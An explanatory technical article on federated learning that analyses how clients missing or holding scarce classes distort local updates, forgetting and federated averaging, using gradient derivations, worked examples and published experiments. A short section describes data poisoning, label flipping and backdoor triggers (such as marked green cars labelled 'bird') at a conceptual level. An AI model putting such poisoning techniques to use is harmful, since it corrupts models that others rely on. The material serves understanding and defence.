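# Missing Classes and Poisoned Data in Federated Learning

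## How federated training works and how local data go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called the client update. The server combines the client updates into a shared global model and sends it back to the clients for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where typed messages and photographs are good training data but too private to upload.

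The method has since spread to groups of organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo learning. In cross-device learning, 50 to 5,000 phones out of millions typically take part in a round. In cross-silo learning, some 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals, take part repeatedly. Bad data from one of five hospitals can move the average a great deal, whereas bad data from a single phone barely affects it.

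In both settings, the training examples never reach the server. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also prevents whoever builds the model from checking that a client's data are complete and correctly labeled.

### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks the clients. If they are phones, it usually picks ones that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The server sends them the current parameters of the global model, $\theta_t$. Each client then runs gradient descent on its own examples. It computes the direction in which the loss, a measure of the model's error, rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. After a number of steps, the client returns its result, and the server combines the results into $\theta_{t+1}$. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Avent and colleagues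 put the usual number of rounds on phones at 500 to 10,000.

The standard rule for combining the results is federated averaging. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and returns the parameters $\theta^k_{t+1}$, then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta^k_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=\theta^k_{t+1}-\theta_t .$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the client update, and $n$ is the total number of examples at the clients in that round (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*). The weight depends only on the number of examples, so a hospital with 3,000 images counts three times as much as one with 1,000, regardless of which classes the images show or whether their labels are correct.

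If every client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, each update is the negative gradient of that client's average loss, times the step size. The weighted average of these gradients equals the gradient on the participants' pooled data, so the server takes the same step it would have taken with the data in one place. In this case, a client that lacks a class does no harm, provided other participants have it.

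Clients normally take many steps, however, because communication is slow compared with local computation. With $E$ passes over its $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$, a client takes $E n_k/B$ steps, so five passes over 600 images in batches of ten take 300 steps. After the first step, each client computes gradients at different parameters, so training is no longer equivalent to pooled training, and averaging the clients' parameters is not guaranteed to produce a good model. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged their parameters, the resulting model was bad. When the two models shared a starting point, the averaged model had a lower loss than either of them. Federated averaging also gives all clients in a round the same starting point, but the models in that experiment were trained on random samples of the same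 data, which real clients seldom have.

### The gradient in the last layer

Faults in local data enter the update through the gradient, and in a classifier the effect is easiest to follow in the last layer. A typical network first turns an input $i$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h_i$. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and scores the class by the product $w_c^\top h_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

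$$p_{i,c}=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h_i)} .$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average over the client's $N$ examples of $-\log p_{i,y_i}$, where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. It is small when the model gives the labelled class a high probability. For one example the loss equals $\log\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h_i)-w_{y_i}^\top h_i$. Differentiating with respect to $w_c$ and averaging gives

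$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(p_{i,c}-\mathbf 1[y_i=c]\bigr)\,h_i ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$ is 1 if the example has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The factor in front of $h_i$ is therefore $p_{i,c}-1$ for examples of class $c$ and $p_{i,c}$ for all others.

If the model gives a photograph labelled "cat" the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the three factors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The factors always add up to zero. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the weight vector for cat moves towards the photograph's features and the other two move away. *MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls these movements pulling and pushing. It writes them as sums instead of averages and leaves out the bias, a constant that many networks add to each class score. The gradient of the bias is the same expression without $h_i$.

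The label appears in the formula only in the term $\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$. If a client has no examples of class $c$, that term is zero for all of its data. If the client has examples of $c$ labeled as another class, the term is 1 for that class instead of for $c$.

### Clients whose data differ

Federated training is simplest when the data are independent and identically distributed (IID). Each client's examples then look like random draws from one common distribution, and its average loss equals the global loss in expectation. With non-IID data, McMahan and colleagues note, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the global one. Avent and colleagues list several ways data can be non-IID. Clients may differ in how often each class occurs, what the inputs of a given class look like, which label a given input receives, or how much data they have. A difference in class frequencies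 is called label skew. A missing class is the extreme case, in which client $k$ has no examples of a class that the global model must recognise.

Researchers mostly create label skew by dividing up an ordinary dataset. McMahan and colleagues took the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, sorted them by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients. Most clients then had images of only two digits. This split is still common, but Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn that results on the easy MNIST images can look better than results on harder ones. Their paper, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, reviews how data affect federated training.

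A more flexible method draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets the skew. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) explains that all clients have identical proportions when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds a single class when $\alpha$ approaches zero.

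Between these extremes, a value of $\alpha$ means little without its exact formula. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) assigns the parameter $\alpha$ to every class and treats 0.5 as severe skew. The 2019 paper multiplies $\alpha$ by each class's overall share, so with ten equally common classes, its $\alpha=5$ corresponds to 0.5 in the 2026 paper. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) instead divides each class among the clients, and at $\alpha=0.05$ its clients hold only two or three classes each.

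Severe skew also does not always mean that classes are missing. A Dirichlet draw gives every class a positive share, so a class is missing only when its share is so small that the client draws no examples of it. For a client that draws 500 examples from ten classes, with parameter $\alpha$ for each class, the chance that a given class is absent is about 9% at $\alpha=0.5$ and about 66% at $\alpha=0.05$. An experiment at $\alpha=0.5$ therefore mainly tests scarce classes rather than missing ones.

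### Four faults of collection

A class may be missing at one client while the others have it. *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), a study of lung tissue images, uses five clients, of which only the fifth has no squamous cell carcinoma. The same gap occurs in real hospital data without being designed. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) contains 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions from four sources. Actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage, and the related Bowen's disease make up 295 of the 2,259 images from a practice in Queensland, whose patients typically have severe sun damage. There are none in two of the three Viennese sources, an archive of old slides and a camera system for monitoring patients at high risk of melanoma, most of whom have many moles. *FLamby* (2022), a collection of federated medical benchmarks, divides a larger skin dataset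 into six clients by site and camera. These four sources are among them, so two of its clients have the same gap.

Studies sometimes leave such clients out. *FHBF* trained models to predict lymphoma using European hospital databases of autoimmune disease, and discarded five databases because they had no lymphoma patients. A model could still have learned from the patients without lymphoma in those databases.

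A class may also be missing at most clients. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroos, which live only in Australia and in zoos, so most phones will never take a picture of one. In the two-digit split of MNIST, each digit is absent from roughly four clients in five. Competition can also leave classes missing. Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson (2025), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets*, describe drug companies that each have data on their own compounds and want to predict adverse reactions together, but would never show one another the full list. Gaps this wide can hurt a model's performance. In *Simulating federated learning for steatosis detection using ultrasound images*, a score for telling fatty from healthy livers (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.90 to 0.70 or less when each site held only one of the two classes.

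The problem is different in principle when every client lacks the class. Breitholtz and colleagues prove that perfect client classifiers can yield a perfect global one if the clients jointly cover all classes and each client's relative probabilities among its own classes match the global ones. Because the proof relies on these ratios, the clients' sets of classes must also overlap. If one client knows only classes A and B and another only C and D, there is no way to compare A with C. A class that no client has seen has no ratios to use. The 2019 skin-image challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration deliberately included such a class. *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy* (2019) reports that entrants had to sort images into nine categories, but the training images covered only eight, leaving out the ninth, "none of the others".

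Most federated methods assume that each class exists at some client. Li and colleagues make this assumption, and *One Round Is All You Need* (2026), a method for hospitals with different specialities, requires at least one hospital to label each disease. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, in which two institutions in the United States and Britain jointly trained a model for a rare muscle disease, makes the same assumption. It is easy to check with two sites, but it is a guess when the clients are a million phones.

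The last fault is a class present under the wrong label. Tschandl and colleagues found that pathologists' diagnoses varied widely within and between their sites, with typing errors, different terms for the same finding and several diagnoses for one lesion. One report read "superficial spreading melanoma in situ, arising in a preexisting dermal nevus". That lesion is a melanoma, but a program that searches the text for "nevus", the medical term for a mole, would label it harmless. The team settled such cases by reading the reports and looking at the images, which a federated server cannot do.

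Missing labels can also become wrong labels. In *One Round Is All You Need*, each hospital labels only the diseases in its own field, so an image may show a disease that nobody there recorded. If the training program treats that missing label as "disease absent", it trains the model on a wrong label.

### Deliberate corruption

In data poisoning, someone corrupts a client's examples or labels, and the client then trains as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and can send the server any numbers. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning because poisoned data also alter the update, and Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is strictly weaker. A data poisoner can choose the inputs and labels used to compute the gradient but can't alter the resulting update directly. However, more people may be able to attempt data poisoning, since it requires only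 influence over what a device records, not control of its software.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack, which Wei and colleagues call denial of service, is meant to ruin the global model's overall performance. A targeted attack is meant to cause particular errors while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In label flipping, for instance, the attacker relabels examples of a source class as a target class, say melanomas as moles, so that the global model makes the same mistake. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong output when an input has a particular feature. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then classifies green cars with that mark as birds. The feature can also be a natural one, in which case the model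 classifies every green car as a bird and the attacker does not need to alter the images that the finished model receives.

Avent and colleagues see a continuum between targeted and untargeted attacks. An attack on a feature that occurs in every test image is untargeted in effect, whatever the attacker intended.

The line between poisoning and honest error is also blurry. If a careless clerk at one client and an attacker at another label the same melanomas "mole", the two clients compute the same gradient. The usual terms still distinguish honest clients, whose data are uncorrupted but may be incomplete, from poisoned clients, whose data someone has corrupted.

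### What to measure

Overall accuracy, the share of test examples that the model labels correctly, is a poor way to detect any of these faults. Of the 3,954 images from the Viennese monitoring system, 3,720 show moles, so a program that always answers "mole" is right 94% of the time but misses all 24 melanomas. In the full HAM10000 collection, the class for actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease has 327 of the 10,015 images, so a model that never recognizes that class can still score almost 97%. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* makes the same objection to accuracy on this dataset. Test sets with equally common classes help only in part. With ten classes, losing one lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points, and doing slightly worse on all ten could lower it as much.

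Class recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of test examples of one class that the model labels correctly. The program that always answers "mole" has a recall of 100% for moles and zero for the other five classes in the monitoring data, so its balanced accuracy, the average recall across the six classes, is 17%. Recall can only be measured on test examples of the class, and a client that never collected a class has none. The Viennese monitoring clinic, for example, could not discover from its own images that a model had stopped recognising actinic keratoses. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate the global model at the server, on a separate test set in which all classes occur equally often.

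Label flipping usually shows up as lower recall for the source class on ordinary test images. A backdoor may not show up in recall at all, because those images do not carry the trigger. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker's chosen label.

A global model that is robust to faulty local data should therefore keep recognising every class, including classes that many honest clients lack, and resist contributions that someone has corrupted. A server that used only one trustworthy hospital's contributions would avoid corrupted ones, but if that hospital were the Viennese monitoring clinic, the model would have no actinic keratoses to learn from.

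## What a missing class does to a client's update

A client that has no examples of a class still returns new values for all the model's parameters, including the weights that score the missing class. Local training changes those weights in the direction determined by the softmax gradient, even though the client's data contain no information about what the class looks like.

### Pushing without pulling

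If a client has no examples of class $c$, the pull on the weight vector $w_c$ is missing from every local step and only the push remains. A step of size $\eta$ is then

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{i,c}\,h_i .$$

Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so every example at the client changes the missing class's weights. Li and colleagues conclude that these weights become less and less accurate as the client trains.

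The effect on predictions depends on the class score. For any image with feature vector $h$, the step changes the score of class $c$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{i,c}\,h_i^\top h .$$

Many image classifiers set negative features to zero before the last layer. The products $h_i^\top h$ then can't be negative, so this change can only lower the score of $c$ or leave it unchanged for every image, including genuine images of $c$ at other clients. If the class also has a bias, the bias falls by $\eta$ times the average probability that the model gives to $c$.

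Each of the client's examples pushes on the missing class's weights in proportion to $p_{i,c}$. If a clinic has photographs of moles but none of melanomas, a mole to which the global model assigns a 30% probability of melanoma pushes the melanoma weights about thirty times as hard as a mole assigned 1%. The moles that look most like melanomas therefore cause most of the damage, and they cause it in the part of the feature space where real melanomas are likely to lie.

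A missing class also affects the weights of the classes the client does have. With complete data, images of C push $w_A$ away from their features, which keeps A's score low on such images. Without images of C, as Li and colleagues point out, only images of the other observed classes push $w_A$ away. Nothing in the client's data then prevents A from scoring highly on an image of C.

This is expected, because C never occurs in the client's data and a model that never predicts C therefore has the lowest local loss. *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky, 2023) describes the same effect through the two terms of the cross-entropy loss. One term, $-w_y^\top h$, rewards a high score for the correct class $y$. The other, $\log\sum_j\exp(w_j^\top h)$, penalises high scores for all classes, so a class that never appears as a label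 in the client's data is penalised but never rewarded.

### A client with 100 A and 200 B

To see how large the effect is, suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and the current global model gives each a probability of 1/3 on every image. An honest client has 100 examples of A, 200 of B and none of C.

The average gradient for a class's bias is the average probability that the model gives the class, minus the class's share of the client's data:

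$$\text{A: } \tfrac13-\tfrac{100}{300}=0,\qquad \text{B: } \tfrac13-\tfrac{200}{300}=-\tfrac13,\qquad \text{C: } \tfrac13-\tfrac{0}{300}=+\tfrac13 .$$

A step of size 0.3 therefore raises the bias of B by 0.1, lowers the bias of C by 0.1 and leaves A unchanged.

After that step the model gives C a slightly lower probability, so the next push on C is slightly weaker. If the client repeats the step on all of its data, and only the biases change, the probabilities develop as follows:

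| Local steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| 100 | 32% | 66% | 2% |

The probabilities of A and B approach the client's proportions of one third and two thirds. The probability of C approaches zero but never reaches it, so the bias for C keeps falling, more and more slowly. A real network also adjusts its weights and earlier layers, which lets it separate images of A from images of B. The probability of C still falls for images of both classes.

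A missing class affects the update differently from a scarce one. If the client had three examples of C among 303, the gradient for C would be its average probability minus about 1%, so the gradient would reach zero once the model gave C an average probability of about 1%. With no examples, there is no such balance point, and how far the score falls depends only on the step size and how long the client trains.

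### When a scarce class behaves like a missing one

Before it reaches that balance, a scarce class can lose ground in the same way as a missing one. To analyse when this happens, *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) divides each client's classes into majority, minority and missing. A majority class $j$ has many more examples than a minority class $r$, which has at least one, while a missing class $s$ has none: $n_j\gg n_r>0$ and $n_s=0$. There is no fixed cut-off between majority and minority.

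The paper then asks whether a local step raises or lowers the score of a minority class on that class's own images. Let $\bar h^{(r)}$ and $\bar h^{(j)}$ be the average feature vectors of the two classes. Let $\bar p_r^{(r)}$ be the average probability of $r$ on images of $r$, and $\bar p_r^{(j)}$ its average probability on images of $j$. If averages stand in for individual images and $j$ is the only class that pushes, the change in the score of $r$ on its own average image is proportional to

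$$n_r\bigl(1-\bar p_r^{(r)}\bigr)\lVert\bar h^{(r)}\rVert^2-n_j\,\bar p_r^{(j)}\,\bar h^{(r)}\!\cdot\bar h^{(j)} .$$

The first term is the pull from the $n_r$ images of the minority class, and the second is the push from the $n_j$ images of the majority class. The push is larger when the ratio $n_j/n_r$ exceeds

$$D_{jr}=\frac{\bigl(1-\bar p_r^{(r)}\bigr)\lVert\bar h^{(r)}\rVert^2}{\bar p_r^{(j)}\;\bar h^{(r)}\!\cdot\bar h^{(j)}} .$$

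The paper calls $D_{jr}$ the deviation bound. According to its first theorem, when $n_j/n_r$ is far above this bound, the update is much more likely to lower the minority class's score on images of that class and raise the scores of other classes on them.

The skin images from the Viennese monitoring system, for example, include 155 moles for every melanoma. Suppose a model gives melanoma an average probability of 50% on melanomas and 5% on moles, and the two average feature vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.5. The bound is then $0.5/(0.05\times0.5)=20$. The ratio of 155 is well above this, so a local step would make the model worse at recognising melanomas even though the clinic has 24 of them. The bound rises as the model learns to give moles a lower melanoma probability, so the harm to a scarce class limits itself. For a missing class, $n_r$ is zero, so no finite bound is high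 enough to prevent the harm.

The FedLC study, named after its method, also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It trained a global model with five clients for 400 rounds, then tested accuracy on every class before and after the next round of local training. After that round, each client's model was more accurate than the global model on the client's majority classes and much less accurate on its minority classes. Accuracy on the client's missing classes fell to nearly zero.

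### The corrected loss

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to how typical the image is of that class, multiplied by how common the class is. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the client's model to estimate this product using the client's own class frequencies. FedLC is instead designed to minimize the average error across classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The best choice is then the class whose probability is highest after dividing by its frequency, which is equivalent to subtracting the logarithm of the frequency from the class's score.

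During training, the same idea requires a scarce class to beat the others by a larger margin before the loss is satisfied. The study replaces the logarithm with a margin that it derives from a bound on test error and that depends on $n_i^{-1/4}$, where $n_i$ is the client's number of examples of class $i$. The published formula omits the labelled class from the sum in the denominator. With that class restored, as in ordinary cross-entropy, the loss for one example with label $y$ and class scores $f_i$ is

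$$-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(f_y-\tau n_y^{-1/4}\bigr)}{\sum_i\exp\bigl(f_i-\tau n_i^{-1/4}\bigr)},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. For the client with 100 A and 200 B, the formula subtracts $0.32\tau$ from the score of A and $0.27\tau$ from the score of B. The loss therefore stays higher on images of A until the model gives A a higher score.

C has no examples, so $n_i^{-1/4}$ is infinite. Taken literally, the formula removes C from the sum, so the client neither pushes nor pulls C's weights. That stops the harm, but *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) warns, about a closely related loss, that the weights of missing classes can become stale while the rest of the model changes. If a client has only one class, such a loss is always zero, and the client learns nothing. Li and colleagues' restricted softmax avoids this by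 weakening the push instead of removing it.

In the FedLC study's main tests, with 20 clients and 400 rounds, the corrected loss raised the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 61.9% when each client had two classes, and from 78.5% to 82.1% when each had eight. With Dirichlet splits, it rose from 37.6% to 54.6% at a concentration parameter of 0.05, and from 60.2% to 73.0% at 0.5.

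The gain at 0.5 is hard to attribute to missing classes, since few classes are wholly absent from a client at that setting. Legate and colleagues tested a similar correction, which multiplies each class's term in the penalty by that class's share of the client's data, and found that its advantage had nearly gone at 0.5. They trained for 4,000 rounds, however, so part of FedLC's gain may come from faster learning rather than a better final model. The FedLC study's own results are consistent with this, since FedLC's advantage over federated averaging at 0.5 fell from 16 percentage points with one pass over the local data per round to 1.4 with twenty.

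*Federated Skewed Label Learning with Logits Fusion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead criticizes FedLC for correcting all examples of a class by the same amount, although some may be easy for a model to classify and others hard. Its alternative trains a second, smaller model at each client and uses that model's scores to adjust the correction for each image.

### What happens to the internal features

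The earlier layers, which produce the feature vectors, also learn from the client's data. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}=\sum_c\bigl(p_{i,c}-\mathbf 1[y_i=c]\bigr)\,w_c .$$

Training moves an image's features towards the weight vector of its own class and away from those of the other classes. At a client that has only classes A and B, this favours features that separate A from B. If the model must also recognise C and D, the client has no examples that require telling C from D. Features that other clients learned for that purpose can therefore fade or change their role without increasing this client's loss.

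The weight vectors of C and D also become more alike. Both move in roughly the same direction, away from the average features of A and B. If they move equally far, the difference between them stays the same while the part they share grows, so the angle between them shrinks. For example, if two perpendicular vectors of length 1 each move by 1 in a third direction at right angles to both, the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to 60. If each moves by 2 instead, it falls to 37.

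Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed this in practice in *Federated Learning with Bilateral Curation for Partially Class-Disjoint Data*, where "partially class-disjoint" means that each client has only some of the classes. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients with a concentration parameter of 0.1 and had each client make ten passes over its data per round. During local training, the angles between missing classes' weight vectors shrank and those between existing classes' vectors widened. Averaging brought the two kinds of angle back to similar values in the global model.

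Those measurements concern the last layer. Fan, Yao and colleagues (2024) simulated the effect on the features in *Federated Learning under Partially Class-Disjoint Data via Manifold Reshaping*. They generated four classes of 5,000 points, each class in its own circle on a plane, and trained a small network that turned each point into three features. When they trained the network on all four classes, the features spread out over the surface of a sphere. With only two classes, the features collapsed into a narrow area, which they call dimensional collapse, and also took up space that belonged to the missing classes, which they call space invasion.

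The same paper looked for collapse on CIFAR-10 by computing the variance of the 50 largest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along one direction, so a high variance among them means that a few directions carry most of the variation. After 100 rounds of federated averaging with ten clients, the variance was 640 with IID data, 814 when each client had five classes, 1,055 with three and 1,274 with two. The measure combines all classes, so it indicates that the features varied along fewer directions but not which classes overlapped.

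The FedLC study offers more direct evidence on that point, though it is only visual. The study plotted test images by their features after local training at a client with 2,608 images of a majority class, 448 of a minority class and none of a third. The majority class formed a recognisable group, while the other two were mixed together. Such plots can mislead because they reduce many dimensions to two, but the pattern is consistent with the gradient.

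The two kinds of damage need different repairs. If local training has only lowered the bias of C, adding a constant to C's score can undo much of the harm. If images of C and D now have nearly the same features, no adjustment to the last layer can separate them, and the earlier layers must learn the difference again.

### Forgetting a class that the global model knew

Researchers call this loss of ability forgetting, a term from the study of models that learn one task after another. Legate and colleagues define it for pairs of clients. If $\theta_t$ is the global model at the start of a round and $\theta^i_{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model after local training, then client $i$'s forgetting with respect to client $k$'s data is

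$$F_{ki}=\mathrm{Acc}_k(\theta_t)-\mathrm{Acc}_k(\theta^i_{t+1}),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_k$ is accuracy on client $k$'s held-out data. If the global model labels 80% of client $k$'s images correctly and client $i$'s model manages only 30%, forgetting is 50 percentage points.

The experiment on forgetting used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a concentration parameter of 0.1 and three passes over the local data per round. Each client had 450 training images and 50 for validation. In round 1,200, forgetting was high for most pairs of clients, and each local model did much better on its own client's data than on the others'. In some cases a model's accuracy on another client's data collapsed completely, particularly when the two clients had no classes in common.

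The correction also tests what causes forgetting, because it removes absent classes from the penalty without changing the data, the network or the averaging. Forgetting fell substantially, which is good evidence that the unopposed push causes much of it. This doesn't prove that missing classes alone are responsible, because the correction also reduces the push on scarce classes.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, had earlier measured separately what a client learns and what it forgets. They tested each local model on two mixtures of classes. The first had the same proportions as the client's data. The second gave each class a weight of $(1-p_c)/(C-1)$, where $p_c$ is the class's share of the client's data and $C$ is the number of classes, so the rarest classes counted most. For the client with 100 A,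 200 B and no C, the first mixture is one third A and two thirds B, and the second is one third A, one sixth B and one half C. On CIFAR-10, local training raised accuracy on the first mixture and sharply lowered it on the second.

These measurements date from 2021 to 2024 and come from image classifiers that are small by today's standards, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern has held up in newer work. In *Learning Critically*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the global model's accuracy on a balanced CIFAR-10 test set with the average accuracy of the locally trained models. The global model was more accurate in most rounds, and its lead grew as the clients' data became more skewed. In the remaining rounds the local models were more accurate on average, so local training sometimes raised accuracy more than forgetting lowered it.

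This trade-off explains why two studies seem to disagree about longer local training. Legate and colleagues found that the accuracy of federated averaging dropped sharply when clients took more than 21 steps, or three passes over their data, per round. In the FedLC study, with five classes per client, accuracy rose from 46% with one pass to 79% with twenty. That study compared models after a fixed number of rounds, and according to the paper, a model with too few local updates has not yet trained properly. Extra passes help an undertrained model learn the classes its clients have, but they also add steps that push down the classes each client lacks.

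A client can't easily notice any of this, because its own test data lack the same classes. When Fan, Zhang and colleagues gave each of ten clients two classes of CIFAR-10, federated averaging produced a global model that was 47% accurate across all ten classes. After each client trained that model further on its own data, the resulting models averaged 92% accuracy on the clients' own test sets.

### Never having learned the class

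The global model can forget a class only if it has learned to recognise it, and in early rounds it often hasn't. *Flashback* (2024) notes that the clients that have taken part so far may not hold all the knowledge available across the full set. In its experiments, accuracy on each class correlated strongly with the number of examples of that class the model had been trained on. He and colleagues found that even in later rounds, a global model can be much worse at some classes than a client with many examples of them.

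Standard measures of forgetting do not detect this failure. Lee and colleagues, for example, calculate forgetting for each class as the global model's highest accuracy on that class in any earlier round minus its final accuracy, and then average over classes. If the model never recognised a class, both accuracies are zero and so is the forgetting. The same is true of $F_{ki}$ when the global model already fails on client $k$'s data. A low forgetting score is therefore reassuring only alongside the recall of each class.

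The size of the update also depends on how well the model is trained. A new model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 10% on any image, so every one of a client's images lowers a missing class's score by a moderate amount. A well-trained model gives a missing class almost no probability on most of the client's images, so mainly the few images that resemble the class lower its score. The update to the last layer can therefore be larger when the model has no knowledge of the class to lose.

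*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case in which each client has only one of ten classes. Clients share predictions on a common set of unlabelled images instead of model parameters, so in the first round a client's model has learned nothing about the other nine classes. The model can reach a low loss by giving the same answer to every image. Existing methods that share predictions did little better than random guessing. When clients could answer "unknown", accuracy reached 67.3%.

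The two failures also need different remedies. A client that has forgotten a class receives a fresh copy of the global model in the next round and can use it as a reference while training. If the global model never learned the class, the copy contains nothing about that class worth preserving, and the model can learn it only from a client that has examples.

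## What averaging does with updates from incomplete data

A client that lacks a class returns an update that lowers the model's score for that class, but the server normally combines that update with others. How much the global model's score drops depends on which other clients take part in the round and how far each of them trains before the server averages the updates.

### One step from every client

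As the first section noted, one full gradient step from every client amounts to a step on the pooled data. If $\eta$ is the step size, $D_k$ the set of examples at client $k$ and $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$, federated averaging gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\Bigl(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in D_k}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\Bigr)=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_k\sum_{i\in D_k}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

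The $n_k$ cancels, so each example has the weight $1/n$ whichever client holds it. *Robustness analytics to data heterogeneity in edge computing* (Qian, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) shows that averaging the clients' parameters after one step is the same as averaging their gradients, if all clients start from the same parameters. With weights $n_k/n$, the averaged gradient equals the gradient on the pooled data. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) states this equality for clients with IID data, but the algebra holds for any labels.

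To see this in numbers, take three clients that each have 100 examples of A and 200 of B, like the client in the previous section, and a fourth that has 300 of C. The global model again gives each class a probability of 1/3. The average gradients for the biases are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client with A and B | 0 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| The client with C | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Average of all four | +1/12 | −1/6 | +1/12 |
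| Average without the client with C | 0 | −1/3 | +1/3 |

In the pooled data, A and C each make up a quarter of the examples and B makes up half. Subtracting these shares from 1/3 gives exactly the average of the four clients' gradients. The biases for A and C both fall slightly, because the model starts by giving each class more probability than its share of the data. C's bias stops falling once its average probability reaches 25%. Including the three clients without C therefore does no harm. If the server leaves out the fourth client, however, C's gradient is four times as large and its bias keeps falling without a stopping point.

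The equality also depends on weighting clients by their number of examples. If the server weights all clients equally, an example from a small client counts for more than one from a large client. This gives more weight to a class that only a small client holds and less to one that only a large client holds.

### Many steps before averaging

The equality no longer holds once clients take several local steps. *FedeRage* (2026) defines client drift as what happens when the clients' paths diverge during local training. According to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, this drift pulls the averaged model away from the best solution for the shared objective.

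The four-client example shows how drift affects a missing class. Suppose all four clients take part, only the biases change, and each step has size 0.3. After ten local steps, the averaged model gives C a probability of about 27%, compared with 28% after ten steps on the pooled data. After 100 local steps, it gives C only 13%, whereas pooled training would settle at 25%.

When a model trains on pooled data, a fall in C's probability increases the gradient from the 300 examples of C, which stops the fall. Clients that train separately lose this feedback. After 100 steps, the fourth client's own model gives C a probability of 98%, so its examples of C produce almost no gradient, even though the other three models have reduced C's probability to 2%. Averaging returns all the clients to the same parameters, where the examples of C can again produce a large gradient, so averaging more often limits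 the damage.

Experiments with real networks show large drops in accuracy under similar conditions. Aiersilan (2026), in *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification*, sorted the training shapes in ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D objects in 40 classes, by class and cut the list into five equal slices, one for each client. The clients had almost no classes in common and made five passes over their data in each of 20 rounds. Federated averaging reached 58.5% accuracy in its best round, compared with 92.3% for a model trained on the pooled data. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much accuracy was lost by separating the data, because the pooled model trained for 200 passes and the clients for only 100.

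Aiersilan also tested methods designed to limit drift. FedProx, which penalises clients for moving far from the global model, reached 71.0%. SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local step using estimates of how the client's gradients differ from the others', reached 64.3%. FedNova did best, at 76.3%, but its lead is hard to explain because it corrects for clients taking different numbers of local steps, and these clients had equal amounts of data and so took practically the same number. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026), FedNova and federated averaging both scored 80.6% on a dataset of clothing images where clients also had equal amounts of data. On Aiersilan's second dataset, head shapes of patients with prematurely fused skull bones, FedNova fell to 50.8% and FedProx led with 75.8%, while pooled training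 reached 100%.

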